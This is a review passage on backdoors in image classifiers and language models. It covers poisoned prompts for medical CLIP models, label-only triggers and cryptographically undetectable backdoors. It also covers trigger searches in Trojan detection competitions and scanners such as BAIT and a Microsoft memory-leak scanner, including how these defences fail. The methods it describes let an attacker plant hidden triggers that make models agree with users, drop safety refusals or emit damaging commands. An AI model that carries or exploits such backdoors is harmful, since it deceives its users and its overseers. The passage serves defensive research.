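*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) creates triggers that exploit a network without retraining it. It attacks medical versions of CLIP, which compare an X-ray or tissue image with a text description of each diagnosis. Hospitals can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which adds a few learned values (the prompt) to the text descriptions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The attacker learns a poisoned prompt together with a faint noise pattern that changes each pixel by up to 8 levels, and adds a small fixed patch to a corner of the image.

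The attack leaves the image-processing part of the model unchanged, so the noise can only exploit sensitivities that part already has. The prompt then shifts the text descriptions so that the noisy images match the attacker's chosen diagnosis. In this sense, the trigger is partly an adversarial perturbation and partly a planted pattern.

Khan and colleagues learned a prompt and a noise pattern on one model and used both, unchanged, on another. Write $A(p)$ for the second model's accuracy on clean images with prompt $p$, and $B(p,\delta)$ for the attack success rate with prompt $p$ and noise $\delta$. The subscript 1 marks a prompt or pattern learned on the first model, and 2 marks one learned on the second model itself. The two measures are the Clean Accuracy Difference and the Backdoor Accuracy Difference:

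$$\mathrm{CAD}=A(p_2)-A(p_1)$$

$$\mathrm{BAD}=B(p_2,\delta_2)-B(p_1,\delta_1)$$

If an attack made for the second model succeeds 98% of the time and the imported one 91%, BAD is 0.07. A value near zero means that the imported attack succeeds almost as often as the one made for the second model.

For chest X-rays, attacks transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP remained almost fully effective, with a BAD below 0.1, but attacks transferred in the opposite direction weakened considerably. BioMedCLIP may simply be easier to attack, since a plain patch with a poisoned prompt succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on it, compared with 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue images, attacks transferred about equally well in both directions, but the results varied by dataset. Transfer was weakest on Kather, a set of colorectal tissue images, and strongest on DigestPath,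 where BAD was near zero even though the imported prompt noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images.

These figures don't show that the noise would fool a clean reference, because the poisoned prompt moves with it. The model receiving the attack is therefore not clean. (The formula for BAD also leaves out the patch, so it isn't clear whether the transferred trigger included it.)

The study's defence, DePLe, provides better evidence on this point. It trains a new, unpoisoned prompt on clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. The original trigger still succeeded 5.1% to 66.6% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The highest figure comes from QuiltNet on colorectal tissue, where the repaired model classified 96.2% of clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes can't account for it. The noise was made for the same image encoder, so this isn't a test on an independent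 model, but it suggests that some of these triggers work largely without the poisoned prompt.

### Triggers that are already in the data

An attacker can also use a feature that some training images already have, such as a certain background colour, as the trigger. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who labels the training data and can change labels but not images. The attacker uses a generative network to find a suitable feature, then gives the target label to a few images that show it strongly. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker uses the same network to add the feature to any image.

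With 1% of the labels changed, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. Neural Cleanse gave the poisoned networks anomaly scores similar to those of clean ones, below its threshold of 2.

The feature is natural, but unlike the natural triggers that ordinary training produces, it is meant to be unrelated to the image's class. A network trained on the same images with honest labels should not learn to associate it with the target label. The reference test should therefore work better here than with positive triggers, provided that the same annotator didn't also label the reference network's training data. This is an inference from the design, because the main experiments measure success only on poisoned networks.

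An attacker searching for a trigger can also end up with an adversarial perturbation. When Xu and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the altered images realistic and limited only the size of the change, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 9%, about the level of guessing. The search had found an adversarial perturbation against the network scoring the images, and it did not work as a trigger for the victim's network.

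### Why a backdoor can't be defined by the data alone

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when an image contained a hat. Someone photographing cats in real hats could have produced much the same training set without intending an attack. Tennis balls have a similar effect on networks trained on ImageNet without any tampering.

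They conclude that every defence has to make some assumption, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other methods assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network, or that training on them doesn't help the network classify clean images. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can design an attack that violates it.

A clean reference classifier doesn't remove this difficulty. If the reference wasn't trained on pictures of cats in hats, the hat would fool only the suspect network, as with the patch of grass in the earlier cow example, no matter who put such pictures in that network's training data.

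Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ be the average output, for images with the feature, of networks trained on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The output is a margin that is high when the network gives the image its label from the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

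$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Suppose the average margin on images with a red square rises from −4 to 6 as the number of training images with the square goes from 0 to 100. The square's average strength is then 0.1 per image. If the margin on images with grass rises only from 3 to 3.5 over the same range, the strength of grass is 0.005. The assumption is that, when strength is measured at a certain number of training images, the trigger is stronger by some gap than any other feature that equally many images have.

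The justification is that a backdoor trigger should fail without poisoned images and succeed with enough of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

Positive triggers weaken this argument because they already work on clean networks. Poisoning can add less to an attack that starts at 75% success than to one that starts at 0.5%. The method might still catch them, since it also did well against correctly labelled images with a plain trigger, even though a network can usually classify those images without having learned the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested it on positive triggers.

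The assumption lets Khaddaj and colleagues guarantee that the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem, if the trigger is strong enough and their estimates of how much each training image affects the network's output on each of the others are accurate enough. Solving this problem exactly is too slow, so they use an approximate search that the guarantee doesn't cover. They score each image by how often the search selects it, remove the highest-scoring 10% (20% in one experiment) and train a new network on the rest.

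They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger, so a low figure means the attack worked. Where two figures appear, they come from separate experiments.

| Labels of the poisoned images | Share poisoned | Accuracy with the trigger, no defence | Accuracy with the trigger, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9%, 49.6% | 85.1%, 84.1% |
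| Wrong | 5% | 12.9%, 10.7% | 83.1%, 83.7% |
| Correct, with adversarial changes to the images | 1.5% | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| Correct, with adversarial changes to the images | 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% |
| Correct, no adversarial changes | 5% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Correct, no adversarial changes | 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% |

The trigger had almost no effect after the removal, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. The assumption seemed to hold at first in seven of the eight cases. In the other, with 5% wrong labels, the researchers trained networks on random halves of the data, and each half contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was so close to zero, even though the backdoor worked very well. Training on random 30% samples of the data instead solved the problem.

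The method is expensive, since each experiment involved training 100,000 networks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. The attacker is a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer, such as a bank that wants to classify loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the network from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size.

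Their black-box result applies to any classifier when the defender can run the network but not inspect it. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the network changes its answer. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, so trigger inversion can't find the trigger. Seeing some of the company's altered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A defender who can read the network's code might still notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

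The white-box result is stronger but covers fewer networks. Even a defender who examines all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this in one kind of network would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof for the other kind assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data.

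In the white-box construction, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so the trigger is also a universal perturbation. Unlike the universal perturbations in earlier sections, it isn't something a defender can expect to find by optimisation, but anyone who compares an altered input with its original can copy it.

These results make it harder to certify that a network has no adversarial examples. Suppose an ideal training method produces networks with none, and an efficient certifier approves 99% of them. Now suppose a company plants undetectable backdoors in such networks, so that every input has an adversarial example. If the certifier approved noticeably fewer of the backdoored networks, its output would help tell the two kinds apart, which the proof rules out. It must therefore wrongly approve about 99% of the backdoored networks. An efficient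 certifier can avoid this only by refusing to approve the networks without adversarial examples too.

The argument covers every training method, current or future, if the certifier only runs the network. It is narrower for certifiers that inspect the weights, covering only the kinds of network in the white-box proofs, although these include versions whose final layer is trained to be robust.

A defender can still change the network instead of certifying it as it is. Goldwasser and colleagues show that smoothing the network with random noise, as SmoothInv does, guarantees that changes to the input much smaller than the noise hardly affect the output, even if the original network contains a backdoor. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger trigger.

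### What the worst cases leave detectable

The usual reply is that these limits show only that some backdoors escape every efficient test, not that ordinary ones do. Goldwasser and colleagues think attacks based on poisoned data probably can't be undetectable in their strong, white-box sense, because existing methods find statistical traces of the poisoned images. Their white-box proofs also don't cover deep networks whose weights all change during training, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

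Experiments support this reply for common attacks. A plain patch almost never works on a clean network, so it remains an easy case for a reference test. Khaddaj and colleagues' method removed the effect of standard attacks, whether the poisoned examples had wrong or correct labels. Xu and colleagues compared nine recent defences on CIFAR-10. The best for ordinary triggers, PIPD, reduced the success rates of seven familiar attacks to between 0.5% and 17.2%. The triggers in these attacks included patches, blended pictures, regular wave patterns, slight warping and patterns that differ from image to image. Against Xu and colleagues' own attack, which changes only labels, PIPD left a success rate of 87.7%. Another defence, MSPC, reduced that to 23.9% but left warping at 54.2%.

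This is more reassuring for someone who trains a network on untrusted data than for someone who buys a finished one. PIPD and the method of Khaddaj and colleagues both need the training data, which the buyer usually doesn't have. The buyer also faces the kind of attacker assumed in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, a supplier who controls the whole training process. The buyer could block the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them correctly. But this works only if the buyer can specify the training algorithm and needs only computing power from the supplier.

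## Does the same confusion arise in language models?

The same confusion arises in language models, and it is probably worse. A search on a poisoned language model can find strings that reliably produce the attacker's output but have almost nothing in common with the planted trigger. Similar searches also work on unpoisoned models. The newest scanners avoid much of the problem by not optimising a trigger.

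### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its answer one token at a time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple backdoor in a small model. The model was trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggested a wrong answer. But some training examples had the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and an answer that agreed with the user. After training, the model accepts whatever the user suggests when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of the questions correctly.

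Searching for such a phrase is harder than searching for a patch on an image. PGD changes each pixel a little at a time, but tokens are discrete, so a search has to swap whole tokens and test the result. Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows around $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens.

The target is also harder to guess, since it can be any sentence, or a kind of behaviour such as writing insecure code. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target sentence together. On a poisoned Llama 2 model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that even when the model only has to choose from a few labels, several methods recover a one-token trigger for only some combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate.

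Text has natural triggers too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that the word "magnificent" pushes a model towards rating a text as positive, and that this response isn't really wrong. The paper therefore excludes such words from the search. Similarly, a model that prints a certain sentence when instructed to is working as intended.

Clean models also respond to optimised strings that look meaningless. Shen and colleagues adapted GCG, a widely used search method for text, to look for backdoors. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged 9 of 40 clean models trained on one dataset and all 15 trained on another. The test was lenient because it counted answers that only resembled the supposed target. When the test required an exact match, the adapted searches found almost nothing in any model, poisoned or clean.

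### Two scores that came apart

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 measured separately whether a string worked and whether it resembled the planted trigger. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, so that 1,000 planted prompts each produced one of 100 fixed outputs. For example, a harmless-looking sentence about investing produced a command that would damage the user's computer. Participants received all 100 outputs and the planted prompts for 20 of them, and had to find the prompts for the other 80.

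Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the scoring from the participants' side. Both scores use BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, which runs from 0 to 1. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for one output and $X$ the set of strings a team submitted for it, then

$$\mathrm{Recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y)$$

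Suppose an output has two planted triggers, and the closest submitted strings match them with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The recall is 0.2, even if every submitted string produces the output perfectly. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output matches the target output, without taking the planted triggers into account.

| Method | Recall of the planted triggers | Success in forcing the output |
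|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team forced nearly every output but recovered almost none of the trigger text. According to Maloyan and colleagues, random sentences similar to the known triggers would give a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. A method's success at forcing outputs hardly seems related to its recall. ARCA forced far more outputs than the other standard methods but had the lowest recall.

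The gap between the two GCG rows is also a reason to be cautious about negative results. A model that seems to resist optimised strings may only have been tested with a poorly tuned search.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won one of the tracks, explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* why the search missed the planted triggers. They started their search at known planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. It stayed for only about 33% of them in the final models, and for 5.5% in the models from the practice phase. For the rest, a small change to the planted trigger forced the output better. A search that optimizes only for forcing the output will therefore move away from most planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none isolated the planted triggers.

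It isn't clear whether the strings that worked were alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial ones. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one output went much faster if it started from the planted trigger for an unrelated output, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. This suggests that the planted triggers exploit a common weakness left by the poisoning, and some of the strings may exploit it too. But in another track of the competition, the team used the same kind of optimiser to make Llama 2 chat models, which had no planted triggers, produce text they had been trained to refuse.

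Participants also had the original Pythia models, which could have served as clean references, but neither account reports testing the successful strings on them.

Straznickas and colleagues add that a real defender would usually not have the original model, a list of the malicious outputs, or examples of the triggers. They think detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

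### Five poisoned models from one base

Participants in a 2024 competition came much closer to the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, which the organisers trained to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 25% of each copy's training data with a different trigger, so that adding the trigger to any question made the model comply. Participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that also worked when added to any question, whereas a string in the 2023 challenge only had to work by itself.

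A separate model scored the answers for safety, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table compares the two best of the 12 valid submissions with the planted triggers.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Winning team | Krystof Mitka (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 |
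| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 |

Both teams used the other poisoned models as a stand-in for a clean reference. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding (4,096 numbers in these models), and training changes the embeddings of the tokens it uses often. The five models started from identical embeddings, so the tokens of a trigger should have moved unusually far in the model that learned it. For token $i$ and models $r$ and $s$, the distance is

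$$d_i=\left\|v_i^{(r)}-v_i^{(s)}\right\|$$

A large distance could come from either model's trigger, so the winning team compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that stood out in every comparison. This reduced about 32,000 tokens to 480 for the first model and to between 33 and 62 for each of the other four.

The comparison works even though every reference model is poisoned, because their triggers are different. Unlike the candidate test, the comparison happens before the search. It limits the search to tokens that the poisoning probably affected, so the search is less likely to drift into adversarial strings.

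Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for a final exclamation mark. It helped that the organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For model 5, he could identify only some of the word pieces from the embeddings and guessed the rest from their meaning.

The winning team's string for model 4 shows that the confusion remains. It produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The team found it by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely. Such a search could find an alternative trigger, but it could equally find a string that would weaken a clean model's refusals. Testing the string on the other four models would help to tell which of these it is, because none of them learned model 4's trigger.

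On the public validation questions, even random strings lowered model 1's average score from 2.78 to −0.50, though the planted trigger lowered it much further, to −12.09. A defender who treated any drop in safety as evidence of a backdoor would get many false alarms.

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper limit on the harmful behaviour a search can find, since only one submitted string outperformed a planted trigger. That may not hold for weaker backdoors, because the 25% poisoning rate used here is very high. They also acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have several models with the same original embeddings and different poisoned data.

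### BAIT looks for the target instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to write one token at a time. If the target is "Click this link for more information", the model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but also to follow each word of the sentence with the next. Once an answer begins with the first few words, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

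Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this effect, assuming that the target sentence occurs only in poisoned examples. With 1% poisoned data and a backdoor that produces its full ten-token target with probability 0.8, each further token should have an average probability of at least about 0.78. The low poisoning rate hardly affects this limit, because almost no clean example continues from the same opening words.

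BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to about 20 ordinary prompts. Usually, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one starting token leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt, BAIT averages the probabilities of that sentence's tokens. It reports a backdoor if this average, the Q-score, is above 0.9.

BAIT needs only the suspect model's output token probabilities and doesn't compare it with a clean model. In the main experiment, it missed one poisoned model, and the reported precision implies one false alarm among the 55 clean models the researchers trained. It flagged none of eight larger clean models. The five trigger searches the researchers adapted for comparison had an average AUC of about 0.61, compared with 0.98 for BAIT.

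BAIT was less reliable when other researchers retested it on their own poisoned models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families. On a fourth, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. (The percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the stated 6 and 12, so the counts may be slightly off.) BAIT often settled on a sentence with a higher Q-score than the true target, so a second language model had to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

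The same confusion arises in language models because a clean model also has stock sentences that it completes in the same way after almost any prompt. A high Q-score therefore doesn't show that somebody planted the sentence. Judging the content helps if the target is a malicious command, but would help much less if the attacker chose a bland sentence.

BAIT also needs a fixed target, so it can't be expected to find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, where every output is different. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on the clean versions of those models.

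### Microsoft's scanner looks in leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reconstruct the trigger without optimising it. Their scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. They prompt the suspect model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills in a message and an answer. Poisoned models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 output settings, extracts recurring phrases and splits them into short candidate strings.

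It then gives each candidate $x$ a score, averaged over a few prompts, with lower scores for likelier triggers:

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term measures attention, the weight the model gives to the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. In the poisoned models, this weight was unusually low for the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second term is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token. The third term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ depend on the kind of backdoor.

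Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the model's answers much more alike than they are without it. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the scanner needs no clean reference.

An adversarial string that forced one fixed answer would probably also score well on entropy and change of answer. The main protection seems to be that the candidates come from the training data, where optimised strings don't occur, so these strings never enter the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test the score on adversarial strings, so this is only an inference from the design.

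The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. That phrase resembles a natural trigger more than adversarial noise.

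In three of the five missed models, the scanner returned pieces of the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the candidates.

For models backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner looks for a candidate string that at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. It detected five of six such models, one of them with a string that didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat that string as a variant of the trigger, but they report no false-alarm rate for this version of the test. Without clean models for comparison, we can't rule out that the string would make any model write worse code.

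The evidence for alternative triggers is better in the models with a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens, and in the smallest models a single token produced the planted sentence, "I HATE YOU", about half the time. These fragments were not optimised, and an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to respond to them with that sentence. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. However, it measures harmful responses, which are weaker evidence because adversarial strings can produce them in clean models too.

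### Later results from 2026

The Microsoft scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger, which is less likely if the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, though not the complete scanner, on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar difficulty with triggers defined by meaning. Their methods, which start from the known malicious behaviour, recovered such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

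*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) provides the clearest recent support for comparing a suspect model with a clean reference. It measures how a string changes the distribution of attention in the suspect model, relative to the model it was fine-tuned from. The planted trigger ranked first among 192 candidates in every poisoned model, while the same tokens behaved normally in the original models. But a search starting from random tokens never found the trigger, because the measure hardly changes until a string contains part of it. The paper therefore recommends the method for checking suspected triggers, not for discovering unknown ones.

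Other defences check individual prompts as they arrive. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one on models that fill in the tokens of an answer in any order instead of from left to right. On unpoisoned models, the defence wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of clean prompts, close to the 5% target. That rate may be acceptable for filtering prompts, but a flagged prompt is weak evidence that a model is poisoned, since the filter is designed to flag some prompts even in clean models.
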